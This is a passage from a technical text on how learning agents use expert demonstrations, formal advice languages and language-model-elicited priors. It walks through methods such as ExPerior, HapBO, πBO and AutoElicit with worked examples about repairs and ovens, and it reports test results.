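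The methods above choose among the three cases by assumption. If the agent assumes that side effects count for 10 points against the drug and trusts the doctor's choice, it concludes that the drug's recovery rate is at most 60%, which is wrong in the second and third cases. If it instead assumes a recovery rate of 70%, it concludes that she counts side effects as at least 20 points against the drug, which is wrong in the third. The difference between the cases matters when the agent advises a patient who counts side effects as 10 points, because the drug is worth −10 points to this patient in the first case and +10 in the other two.

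The analyst should ask her, "Of 100 patients like this one, how many would recover with the drug, and how many without it?" If she says 70 and 50, she is avoiding the side effects. If she says 50 both times, she thinks the drug is useless. Her behaviour with other patients could reveal the same thing. If she prescribes the drug to people who can't suffer the side effects, she must believe it works.

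No such question or observation can separate the first explanation from the third. The doctor has the same beliefs and values in both, so her treatments and answers would be the same. Checking whether she is right requires outcomes from patients who took the drug. She never prescribes it, so the analyst needs data from a trial or from doctors who do. Asking how many patients she has seen take the drug also helps. If she has seen only two, the agent should give her belief little weight.

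### Learning how far to trust an expert

Sometimes a learner sees an expert's results but not the actions that led to them. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues analyse this case for bandit problems in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (2025, also titled *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts*). They first assume that the expert always takes the best action. The learner then raises the probability of a possible world if the best action in that world would tend to produce the observed results.

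Their theorem measures the benefit by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that action i is the best. Entropy is zero when the agent knows the best action and largest when all actions are equally likely to be best. If the agent updates on expert data D and then uses Thompson sampling, its expected regret over T steps is at most

C × √(T × (H − I))

Here C is a constant that depends on the problem, H is the entropy before the agent sees the data, and I is the average amount by which the data reduce it. With four equally likely candidates, H is ln 4, or 1.39. Data that narrow these to two halve the entropy and reduce the bound by 29%, and data that identify the best action reduce the bound to zero.

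The data can also be useless to a learner. If the best action gives the same distribution of results in every possible world, the learner can't tell from those results which action it is. For instance, if the better of two repair techniques always succeeds nine times in ten, a newcomer can't tell from a log with that success rate which technique the mechanic used. In simulations with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, expert data didn't help the learner in such symmetric cases. When the results differed slightly between worlds, 2,000 expert results almost eliminated regret. When the best action in the true world always gave one particular result, five were enough.

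Real experts don't always take the best action. A few random errors usually only slow the learner down. But an adversary who chooses misleading results often enough can make the learner confident in a wrong belief, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore have the learner update the prior over the expert's habits along with its beliefs about the world. At each step, the learner uses either its own result or the expert's, whichever it expects to be more informative about the best action.

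An agent can use a demonstrator's results to judge his reliability. Suppose the agent knows from its own trials that one repair technique succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. A stranger's log shows five successes in ten repairs. That record is about nine times as likely if he picked a technique at random each time as if he always used the better one. If the agent initially considered both explanations equally likely, the probability that he is a reliable expert falls from 50% to about 10%. An agent that knew nothing about the techniques could not tell whether the stranger had chosen badly or the repairs were hard.

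Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested an expert who took the best action half the time and otherwise chose at random. In worlds where a good expert's results would be very informative, a learner that trusted this expert completely had high regret throughout. A learner that modelled the expert's behaviour came to rely on its own data. The second learner's method assumes that experts can choose their actions badly but cannot falsify results, and that their habits don't change.

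### Experts who see what the learner cannot

An expert's actions can also look inconsistent because the expert knows something that isn't in the records. A teacher may treat two students with the same grades differently because the students learn differently. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram et al., 2024) uses this variety to build a prior. Its method, ExPerior, assumes that each demonstration comes from a different case, that the expert could see the unrecorded fact about that case, and that the learner will face a new case from the same population.

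Suppose that in 1,000 repairs of various machines, experts used technique A in 70% of them, technique B in 30%, and technique C in none. An imitator would use A every time, or keep switching between A and B. ExPerior infers that A is probably best for about 70% of machines and B for about 30%. For each new machine, it starts from this belief and uses Thompson sampling to find out which technique works best. The demonstrations reduce the entropy of the belief about the best technique from 1.10 to 0.61 nats, and the learner hardly needs to try C.

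Many priors over the hidden facts would explain the same demonstrations. If the analyst knows the prior's general shape, such as a Beta distribution, ExPerior picks the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. Otherwise, it looks for the prior μ that stays closest to an uninformative one, μ₀, while still explaining the demonstrations:

minimise KL(μ ‖ μ₀), subject to a mismatch with the demonstrations of at most ε

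KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If μ₀ is uniform, the solution is the maximum-entropy prior, which assumes as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show.

Balazadeh and colleagues tested both versions on bandits with ten actions, 1,000 demonstrations and 1,500 rounds of learning. The table gives the average regret, grouped by the entropy of the best action.

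| Prior | Low entropy | Medium entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta prior learned from demonstrations | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| True prior | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| Maximum-entropy prior, approximate sampling | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| True prior, approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |
| Normal prior learned from demonstrations | 546.5 | 492.5 | 461.8 |

The learned Beta prior did about as well as the true prior, which was also a Beta distribution. The maximum-entropy prior did worse, but so did the true prior when run with the same approximate sampler, so most of the loss in performance comes from the sampling. A normal prior, which has the wrong shape, led to 11 to 47 times as much regret as the maximum-entropy prior, so the maximum-entropy prior is safer when the analyst doesn't know the shape.

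Regret rose roughly in proportion to the entropy of the experts' choices. A learner can copy experts who nearly always do the same thing, because the hidden facts hardly matter, but it has to find out much more for itself when their choices vary widely. The theorem by Jarne Ornia and colleagues uses the square root of the entropy instead, but it gives only an upper bound on regret. Balazadeh and colleagues also derived a bound for a simpler algorithm that tries actions in proportion to how often the experts use them. With two actions, this bound grows almost linearly with entropy. An analyst could therefore estimate how much the demonstrations will help by computing the entropy before training, provided that the experts' choices vary because of hidden facts rather than errors.

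ExPerior tolerated a fair amount of expert error. The Beta version's regret was 8.6 when experts chose the best action half the time and otherwise picked at random, compared with 9.1 when experts were perfect. Random errors spread evenly over the ten actions, so the good actions remain the most common. When experts chose entirely at random, regret rose to 22.8.

For MDPs, the method represents the prior by a set of neural networks that each estimate the value of every action. It trains them on the demonstrations, then picks one at random for each episode. In Deep Sea, a 30-by-30 grid with one hidden goal, ExPerior earned more than the other methods for all four ways of placing the goal. In Frozen Lake, a five-by-five map, each move loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and hitting a hazard loses 100. Only the experts could see the hazards. With nine hazards and moderately reliable experts,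 the maximum-entropy version averaged 6.0, the best possible for a learner that can't see the hazards, while a learner without demonstrations averaged −23.3. With very unreliable experts, ExPerior averaged −22.6, hardly better than having no demonstrations. A rival method that gives optimistic rewards to the experts' paths still averaged 6.0 with those experts, but fell to −30.7 when there were only two hazards.

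### What a knowing expert never shows

In the fully observable version of Frozen Lake, the best average score with nine hazards is 12.7 points per episode. Seeing the hazards therefore adds almost seven points, which imitation cannot recover. Researchers call this shortfall the imitation gap. It does the most harm when the learner could find out the missing fact but has never seen anyone do so.

Suppose that at each breakdown one of two parts is worn, each equally often. The mechanic can hear which one and always replaces it. The agent can't hear the machine, but it could run a €30 test to find out. Replacing the wrong part wastes €200. The mechanic never needs the test, so it never appears in her log. An agent that imitates her log therefore picks a part at random and wastes €100 per breakdown on average, instead of spending €30 on the test.

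Inferring beliefs from her actions can make this worse. Benac and colleagues' constraints would treat the test as at least ε worse than replacing a part, because the mechanic never ran it. Thompson sampling wouldn't choose the test either, because it acts as if one hypothesis about which part is worn were true, and the test would then be a waste of money. An agent that plans over its own beliefs, like the one managing the finches, would compare €30 with €100 and run the test.

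ExPerior avoids part of the problem by assuming that the hidden fact stays the same while the learner repeats the task, so the learner can eventually discover it by trying actions. Balazadeh and colleagues note that if the fact changes every episode and the learner cannot observe it, regret must grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, if there are two actions and each is best half the time, the learner will be wrong half the time whichever it chooses.

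Demonstrations can still supply the agent's prior, in this case that each part is worn half the time. But they contain no information about the test, so somebody has to tell the agent that it exists and how reliable it is. The analyst could ask the mechanic what she would do if she couldn't hear the machine, or have her diagnose a few breakdowns with ear protectors on and record what she tries first.

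## Formal languages: writing expert advice so a program can use it

The mechanic could tell the agent about the €30 test in one sentence, but a program can't calculate with that sentence until it is rewritten in a formal language, in which every statement has a fixed form and meaning. In the HapBO method (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, *HAPBO*, 2026), a language model translates an expert's sentences into a small formal language. An ordinary program then turns the translation into a map of where good solutions probably lie, and this map guides a search method called Bayesian optimisation.

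### Searching with few trials

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting when each trial is slow or expensive. Suppose the workshop hardens gears in an oven and wants to find the temperature that makes them hardest. Each trial takes a day. This is a bandit problem with very many actions, in which similar actions give similar results. After each trial, the program fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the hardness at every temperature and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then uses an acquisition function to score how useful each temperature would be to try next, and tries the one with the highest score.

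A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any trial that falls short as zero. A temperature whose predicted hardness equals the current best, with a standard deviation of 5 points, scores about 2. A temperature whose predicted hardness is 5 points worse, with a standard deviation of 10, also scores about 2, because it has a better chance of beating the current best by a large margin.

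### From a sentence to a map

The analyst starts with a task card that describes the system, the range of each setting and the goal. The card can include the expert's own words. A second card, the same for every problem, defines the Prior Specification Language (PSL). A language model reads both cards and writes a belief document. PSL includes statements for a peak, a trend, a threshold, a trade-off between two settings, a region to avoid, and an exact value at a given point. Most statements need a weight and a tag that records where the belief came from.

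If the expert says "850 degrees is best, and I'm 90% sure it's between 810 and 890", the model writes a peak with those three numbers. A program then checks the document and rejects unknown statements and values outside the permitted range. It sends any error back to the model, which has up to four more attempts to correct it. The check can't catch a mistranslation that follows these rules. If the model wrote 580 instead of 850, the document would pass as long as the oven can reach 580 degrees.

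The compiler turns a valid document into a map in five steps:

1. Rescale every setting to run from 0 to 1.
2. Draw each statement as a fixed mathematical shape. A peak is a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the width of the 90% interval divided by 1.645, here about 24 degrees.
3. Multiply the shapes by their weights, add them to a baseline, subtract the regions to avoid, and replace negative totals with zero.
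4. Multiply by any preferences between categories, and rescale the result so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.
5. Insert the exact values that the expert gave for particular points.

No step is random, so the same document always produces the same map. In the example, the map's value is 1 at 850 degrees, 0.47 at 880 and nearly 0 at 700.

The compiler uses the expert's interval unchanged, so if she tends to be overconfident, the analyst has to widen it beforehand. If she makes only one statement, the rescaling in the fourth step also removes the effect of its weight, so a peak with a weight of 0.2 ends up the same as one with a weight of 0.8. She can then express her doubts only through the interval and a separate number, the trust α.

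HapBO computes the trust α by multiplying the confidence stated in the document, from 0.2 to 0.9, by a rating for the source of the beliefs. The rating is 1 for a belief the expert stated, 0.9 for one she confirmed, 0.85 for one from the literature, and 0.65 or 0.4 for the language model's own. A document with a confidence of 0.9 whose beliefs the expert confirmed therefore gets an α of 0.81. The result must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Giroux and colleagues call this rule simplistic and invite others to replace it. Its main weakness is that it gives the most influence to the experts who sound most certain. Scores on seed questions would be a better basis for trust.

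### Delaying an option without excluding it

At every trial, HapBO multiplies the usual score by

M(x) = (1 − α) + α × π(x)

where π(x) is the map's value for option x. If α is 0.8, an option with a map value of 0 keeps a fifth of its score. The table shows how this works in the oven example (the scores are invented).

| Temperature | Map value | Multiplier | Score at the start | After weighting | Score after trials near 850 | After weighting |
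|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 880 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 10 | 5.7 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 700 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1.8 |

The program starts at 850 degrees. As it learns about that region, it has less to gain there. Eventually 700 degrees has the highest weighted score, although the expert had ruled it out. The advice delays this trial but can't prevent it. PSL statements can't remove an option either. An analyst who wants a hard limit has to build it into the range of allowed settings.

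### What the regret guarantee covers

Giroux and colleagues prove a guarantee for simple regret, which is how far the best option tried so far falls short of the best possible one. With expected improvement as the score, the map raises the known upper bound on simple regret by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α × (1 − π(x*)))

where x* is the true best option. If α is 0.8, the factor is 5 when the expert has completely ruled out the best option, 1.7 when the map gives it 0.5, and 1 when the map gives it the highest value, however wrong the map is elsewhere. Since α can't exceed 0.9, the factor never exceeds 10.

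The proof assumes that measurements have no noise, that the unknown function has the smoothness built into the model, and that the model's settings, the map and the trust stay fixed during the search. It compares upper bounds, so an actual search with a bad map could do more than five times as badly as one without a map. A factor of 5 is also large in a short search. When a search tunes d settings of a smooth function, the bound shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d) over n trials, so with four settings, offsetting a factor of 5 takes about 5⁴, or 625, times as many trials.

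With noisy measurements and a different score, the total reward lost can grow in proportion to the number of trials. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B 0.5, and the expert has ruled out A with a trust of 0.8. The program will then choose A only when its score is more than five times B's, which becomes very rare once both have been measured. Even after the measurements show that A is better, the program will choose B almost every time, losing 0.5 on each of those trials. Reducing the trust in proportion to 1/t on trial t limits the extra loss to roughly the logarithm of the number of trials. Giroux and colleagues keep the trust fixed because their searches last 8 to 30 trials and only the best setting found matters. For an agent whose losses count on every repair, the trust should shrink over time.

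### The tests

The largest test covered 40 tasks in which the program tuned a machine-learning method's hyperparameters, the settings people normally choose before training, such as the learning rate. Each search had 16 trials, and a language model supplied all the beliefs. The table shows the final simple regret, measured as validation error, for five types of machine-learning method.

| Search method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network | Support vector machine | Average |
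|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HapBO | 0.0022 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.0052 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |
| ColaBO | 0.0014 | 0.0031 | 0.0022 | 0.0102 | 0.0028 | 0.0039 |
| No belief | 0.0020 | 0.0243 | 0.0020 | 0.0119 | 0.0059 | 0.0092 |
| Random search | 0.0029 | 0.0387 | 0.0023 | 0.0094 | 0.0191 | 0.0145 |

HapBO had the lowest average, but about two-thirds of its advantage over Bayesian optimisation without a belief came from random forests. The map made no real difference for logistic regression and boosted trees. HapBO used about 15,000 language-model tokens (word fragments) at the start and none during the search, while LLAMBO, which consults a language model throughout, used about 80,000 tokens per trial.

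The neurostimulation test comes closest to using a real expert. The task was to find the electrode on a rat's motor cortex that produced the strongest response in a given hindlimb muscle. Each search was limited to 12 trials and used one of 40 recorded response maps from six rats. An expert who had run similar experiments wrote one sentence saying that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes usually work best. The language model translated this sentence and added its own beliefs. With the resulting belief map, the search needed less than half the 12 trials to reach the level that Bayesian optimisation without a belief reached at the end. A map based on data from 17 other animals did the same, but the language model's beliefs alone gave no improvement. In the main comparison, the electrode that HapBO finally chose gave 78.5% of the best possible response, against 76.6% without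 a belief, so the sentence mainly reduced the number of trials needed. The test used only one sentence from one expert, which happened to be correct.

To test misleading advice, Giroux and colleagues placed the peak at the worst setting of each of the 40 tasks. HapBO did badly at first, then recovered better than every other method given similarly misleading advice except BORA, which lets a language model propose regions during the search. They acknowledge that in a short search, a misleading map can still be worse than no map.

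They also varied the trust while keeping the maps fixed. With good maps, every trust value from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the final regret by about 55%. With misleading maps, the regret rose as the trust increased. In these tasks, low trust gave nearly all the benefit at much less risk, probably because most untried options have similar scores early in a search, so a 10% difference is enough to decide between them.

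The translation loses much of the detail. In another test, the researchers wrote formulas to stand in for the expert's beliefs about functions of 6 to 15 variables. When a formula's correlation with the true function was 0.9, the compiled map's correlation with the formula was only 0.38, though the map was usually high at the formula's best point. Stronger language models copied the formulas more faithfully, but the final regret hardly changed. PSL can represent any map if the document lists enough exact values, but with ten settings, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many values. When an expert has one or two beliefs, the analyst can plot the compiled map and ask her whether it matches what she meant.

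### Influence that fades, and a model that believes the advice

HapBO limits how much the advice can ever matter. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, instead make its influence fade. The user states a probability distribution π(x) for the location of the best option, and at trial n the program multiplies the usual score by

π(x)^(β/n)

where β measures the user's confidence. The exponent shrinks towards zero, so the multipliers for all options approach one. In their experiments, β is a tenth of the planned number of trials, or 5 for a search of 50. Suppose the user considers an option one-hundredth as likely to be the best as her favourite. The table compares how much of its score it keeps, relative to the favourite, under πBO and under HapBO with a trust of 0.8.

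| Trial | πBO | HapBO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

πBO almost excludes the option at first but is more lenient than HapBO from the fifteenth trial on. This suits long searches, while HapBO's floor matters most in short ones. The regret bound for πBO therefore approaches the ordinary one whatever the user believed, provided that she gave every option some probability. But the influence follows a timetable, so correct advice fades as fast as wrong advice.

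When the belief was a narrow distribution centred on the worst region, πBO recovered within 100 trials to about the same regret as a search without the belief. On an image-classification task, it did better after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. Hvarfner and colleagues centred the beliefs for that task on published default settings, which came from earlier tuning, so part of the search had already been done. When Giroux and colleagues gave πBO and HapBO the same maps, πBO did as well as HapBO with good maps but worse with misleading ones.

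A third safeguard changes the model's predictions as well as the choice of trials. ColaBO, from *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023), conditions the Gaussian process on the user's belief. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, so the program can draw many functions from it and give more weight to those that fit the belief. Later observations shift the weights, much as they did for the finch experts. The belief can also concern the best achievable value or a preference between two options, which a map of locations can't express. For example, someone who knows that no setting gets the error below 5% can tell the program that there is nothing better to find once it reaches 5%. The extra sampling makes ColaBO slow. In the hyperparameter tests, it took about 104 seconds per trial, compared with 0.2 for HapBO, though the machines differed.

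### Statements about dynamics, rewards and policies

All of these methods let an expert express beliefs about where the best option lies. In an MDP, the agent also needs beliefs about what happens after each action. RLang, a formal language first published in 2022, has statements for every part of an MDP. The table shows three of these statements for the workshop, in simplified notation.

| Subject | What the mechanic says | Statement |
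|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | "A new machine always works." | if broken and action = replace: next state = running |
| Rewards | "It costs €600." | if action = replace: reward = −600 |
| Policy | "After two failed repairs, buy a new one." | if broken and failed_repairs ≥ 2: execute replace |

Terms such as "broken" and "failed_repairs" are features, which are conditions or numbers that the program computes from the current state. The last statement works only if the state includes the number of failed repairs, so writing the advice down can show the analyst that the MDP's state is missing a variable.

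An interpreter turns the statements into a partial model of the world and a partial policy, which different learning algorithms can use. The agent learns whatever the statements don't specify. If the algorithm treats the first statement as certain, it gives the mechanic's remark the weight of infinitely many observations, and observing a faulty new machine could never change its estimate. An analyst can avoid this by converting the statement into pseudo-counts.

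Writing RLang takes some programming skill, but *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that language models can translate ordinary sentences into it, and that agents trained with these translations don't have to learn from scratch. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, have a language model write a whole policy from a task description. One of the policy's rules is that an agent should pick up the key in front of it if it has no key and the door is still closed.

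They tested such policies in small grid worlds, where the learner was a neural network that estimates the value of each action. They first trained the network on successful attempts by the advice policy. During learning, the agent then followed the advice with probability ε/2, acted at random with probability ε/2, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. With ε at 0.4, it follows the advice about one step in five. The advice has less influence as ε shrinks, as it does in πBO. In three tasks that involved unlocking a door, an agent without advice earned almost nothing for most of the training, and the advised agent improved much sooner.

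A network trained on the advised actions also copies their mistakes, which it later has to unlearn. Kadkol and Wong therefore tried a second method, which estimates how much reward usually follows each situation under the advice and gives every action in that situation the same starting value. Situations where the agent holds the key then start with a higher value, but no action for getting the key is favored over another. They tested this on a task with eight sub-skills by replacing one or two of them in the advice with random actions, and the agent still learned faster than one without advice. However, random actions sometimes find the key by luck, so advice that always led away from it would be a harder test.

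### A prior policy that yields to experience

Policy advice can also be probabilistic. In G-learning, a method from Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, the analyst specifies a prior policy ρ(a|s), the probability of each action a in state s before learning. The agent learns an estimate G(s, a) of the long-run cost of each action and computes its policy from both:

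π(a|s) = ρ(a|s) × exp(−β × G(s, a)) / Σ ρ(a′|s) × exp(−β × G(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′. When β is zero, the policy equals the prior. As β grows, the policy depends more on the estimated costs and less on the prior. Suppose the prior gives repairing first a probability of 80%, but only 30% of repairs succeed. Repairing first then costs €720 on average, and replacing costs €600. If the estimates are accurate and costs are in hundreds of euros, the probability of repairing first falls as follows.

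| β | Probability of repairing first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 1% |

Fox and colleagues increase β in proportion to the number of learning steps. On that schedule, a prior of 99% takes 3.3 times as long as one of 80% to fall to even odds, so overconfidence slows learning but does no permanent damage. They recommend a prior policy that contains everything the analyst knows and nothing more. For instance, the policy can give moving into a wall a low probability to express that it is usually but not always a mistake.

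The gradual change also corrects a bias. Suppose two actions both cost 6, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 7. The lower estimate is 5 three times in four, so an agent that always uses it will, on average, estimate the cost at 5.5. Averaging over the prior policy avoids this error early on, when the estimates are noisy. In G-learning, the prior therefore affects the estimated costs as well as the choice of action, and Fox and colleagues warn that a wrong prior can hinder learning. Their experiments used a uniform prior, so they show the benefit of committing gradually but do not test expert advice.

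Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos (2018), in *Bayesian Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Prior Knowledge Rules*, use a similar formula for rewards:

probability of a ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)) × f(a)

Here Q is the estimated long-run reward, and f is a factor set by rules based on what has happened so far. One rule sets f to zero for any action that previously left the state unchanged, such as walking into a wall. Another sets f to zero for any action that would undo the last one, such as going left immediately after going right. These rules significantly sped up learning in mazes.

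A factor of zero works like a prior probability of zero, because no estimate of Q, however high, can make the agent choose the action again. Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos intend the rules for worlds where actions have nearly certain results. The rules would do harm in the workshop, where a failed repair leaves the machine broken, so the first rule would forbid repairs forever after one failure. Even if 70% of repairs succeed, there is a 30% chance that the first attempt fails and triggers this ban. A small positive factor would discourage repeating the repair without forbidding it.

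### Advice that steers choices but leaves beliefs alone

In HapBO, πBO and the rule-based method, advice affects what the agent tries but not its predictions. This limits the damage from bad advice, which can't distort how the agent interprets its data. The analyst also doesn't have to reconcile policy advice with the expert's beliefs about dynamics, but a contradiction between them then goes unnoticed.

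Storing only the expert's recommendation causes problems when circumstances change. Suppose the mechanic recommends replacing the machine at once because only 40% of repairs succeed, and the price of a new machine then rises from €600 to €900. Repairing first now costs €840 on average, which makes it the better choice. An agent that stored the 40% can work this out immediately, but one that stored only "replace" will keep replacing the machine. Since this yields no information about repairs, the agent may take a long time to discover its mistake.

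The agent also can't use its observations to judge advice that only guides its actions. Such advice keeps its influence, or loses it on a schedule, whether or not its predictions come true. When an expert's belief is part of the model, each result makes that belief more or less probable. Correct advice about actions improves the agent's model only through the trials it leads to, whereas Poupart and Pavlov's agent had a more accurate model before its first trial.

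The €30 test was worth running because guessing which part was worn cost €100 on average. If the parts become cheaper and a wrong guess wastes €50 instead of €200, guessing costs €25 on average and the agent should skip the test. The agent can work this out if the analyst has written down what the test costs, what it reveals and how often each part is worn. An agent told only to "run the test first" will keep paying €30 to avoid an average loss of €25.

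## Language models in place of the expert

In HapBO's largest test, a language model replaced the human expert, supplying the beliefs as well as translating them. Any analyst who needs a prior can do the same, since a language model's training text covers most subjects and it can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. As with the mechanic, the analyst has to check both the model's best guess and its stated certainty.

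### The recipe

Suppose an analyst wants to predict house prices from eight features, such as floor area and age, but has data on only 20 sales. If the analyst rescales every variable to a standard deviation of 1, a regression coefficient of 0.4 for floor area means that a house one standard deviation larger sells for 0.4 standard deviations more, other features being equal. The analyst describes the task and features in words to a language model, which returns a prior for each coefficient as a mean and a standard deviation, such as 0.4 and 0.15.

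Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) developed this recipe into a full method, *AutoElicit*. To depend less on any one wording, they had a language model write ten versions of each of the prompt's two parts, then mixed the answers from all 100 combinations into one prior. An expert can add knowledge in plain sentences. When they added that people with a urinary infection wake more often at night, the prior for that coefficient moved upwards.

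Their most convincing test used private data, which the language models could not have seen in training. The task was to detect urinary infections from sensors in the homes of 78 people with dementia, and clinicians had labelled 371 days of the data. With the elicited prior, the regression needed only about 15 labels to match the peak accuracy of one with a standard normal prior, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study.

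A standard normal prior is easy to beat, however. In a linear regression with ten independent features, it implies predictions with ten times the variance of the outcome. Another prior can therefore do better just by being narrower, even if its means are uninformative.

### A stricter comparison

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compares language models' priors with stronger alternatives, which are also centred on zero, but the data determine how wide they are. The language models' priors came from Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller, cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows the typical prediction error on new cases after training on 20 cases. It uses Claude's answers, except for New York, where only Gemini answered.

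| Data | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, simulated prices | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real prices | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Zou and Liu count New York as a clear gain, the next two as marginal and the last as a loss. The diabetes result depends heavily on which prior the language model's is compared with. Its prior reduced the error by 13% against a standard normal prior, but nearly all of that came from its being narrower. The loss on real California prices comes from a few extreme test cases. Among cases within the range of the training data, the language model's prior had the lowest error of all. The New York gain shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100.

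Three controls tested where the gains came from:

- **Hidden names.** With features called "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a standard normal prior every time. The Gemini model returned means at or near zero on all 28 problems. The gains therefore depend on what the features are called.
- **New data.** The 1,434 New York sales took place in May and June 2026, after the training data of both language models ended. The models can't have memorised these sales, though they may have absorbed general facts about house prices.
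- **Wrong descriptions.** The researchers gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the prior followed the descriptions. It then increased the error to 10% above that of a standard normal prior.

In another test, the prompt described three problems from physics and economics without stating their formulas. The Gemini model gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but often got the sizes of the relevant ones wrong.

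Zou and Liu selected another 18 problems from public data collections, using a rule fixed in advance. With 20 training cases, the Gemini model's prior beat the best zero-centred prior on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. The difference was small or uncertain on eight, and the Gemini prior did worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions were unrelated to how the data were generated. An analyst can screen out such cases, but the other two, on air quality and voting, had ordinary descriptions.

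### Why twenty answers are worth one

Asking more people usually improves an estimate because their errors partly cancel out. Zou and Liu tested whether the same is true of language models by comparing each answer with the coefficients fitted to the full data. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, companies and rewordings, and 0.89 to 0.99 between the two companies alone. The average of 20 answers from the Gemini model was no more accurate than a single answer.

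On the California data, most of the shared error arises because the language models gave roughly the effect of each feature on its own, whereas a coefficient is the effect of a feature with the others held fixed. For instance, houses with more bedrooms sell for more largely because they are bigger, so a prior that gives bedrooms and floor area their full separate effects counts much of the same effect twice. This confusion accounts for 97% of the squared error in the Gemini model's answers. Telling the model to hold the other features fixed, and supplying all the correlations between them, barely helped.

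The danger comes from pooling such answers as if they were independent. Suppose each of K answers has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If ρ is zero, this variance is σ²/K, the same as an analyst gets by multiplying the K distributions together. If ρ is 0.95, the variance never falls below 0.95σ², so any number of answers is worth at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, independent answers. The table shows the effect for ρ = 0.95, assuming each answer is well calibrated on its own.

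| Answers multiplied | Standard deviation the pool implies | Actual standard deviation of its error | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 95% |
| 3 | 0.58σ | 0.98σ | 75% |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 0.98σ | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.97σ | 16% |

The same happened with real answers. As the number of answers multiplied together rose from 1 to 20, the share of the pool's 90% intervals that contained the true coefficient fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data and from 42% to zero on the simulated California data.

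This kind of false confidence makes a learning agent slower to change its decisions. If a language model gives the workshop a Beta(7, 3) prior 20 times and the analyst multiplies these priors together, the result is Beta(121, 41). The agent then needs 81 failed repairs in a row, instead of five, before it prefers to replace the machine.

AutoElicit avoids this problem because it mixes its answers instead of multiplying them. The variance of a mixture is the average of the stated variances plus the variance between the answers, so it doesn't shrink as answers accumulate. The rewordings still don't correct the mean. When Zou and Liu combined 60 answers from 20 rewordings, the estimate moved slightly closer to the truth on one dataset and further away on two.

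### How often the stated intervals are right

The recipe also takes the width of the prior from the language model. Zou and Liu cite *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, in which Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. For regression coefficients, which that study did not cover, Zou and Liu found coverage from 10% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the language model, so no single correction would fit every case.

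The highest coverage that Hobor and colleagues found was 44%, well below 65%, the lowest figure for human experts' 95% intervals. If errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, a belief given the weight of 60 observations should get the weight of about 5 when coverage is 44%, and of less than one when it is 9%. Larger language models had higher coverage, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. More reasoning before answering widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly improve coverage.

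Some errors also went in the same direction. On questions about American health, the median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A wider interval can allow for such a bias but can't remove it.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the widths with questions whose answers they knew, much as Cooke's classical model uses seed questions. For each question they divided the error by the width of the stated interval, and they took a high quantile, q, of these ratios. For each new question, they replaced the stated interval with one that reached q times its width on either side of the estimate. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. They report that q was usually between 2 and 5 and describe this as widening the intervals two to five times. By their formula, however, the corrected interval is 2q times as wide as the stated one, or four to ten times as wide. The method needs at least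 15 questions with known answers for each language model and subject.

### Letting the data set the weight

An analyst can keep the language model's means and ignore its stated certainty. In the version Zou and Liu tested, the prior for each coefficient has the stated mean mⱼ and a variance τ² that is the same for all coefficients. The computer chooses the τ² that makes the observed data most probable. If the features are uncorrelated, the answer has a simple form:

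τ² = (average of (zⱼ − mⱼ)²) − σ²/n, or zero if this is negative

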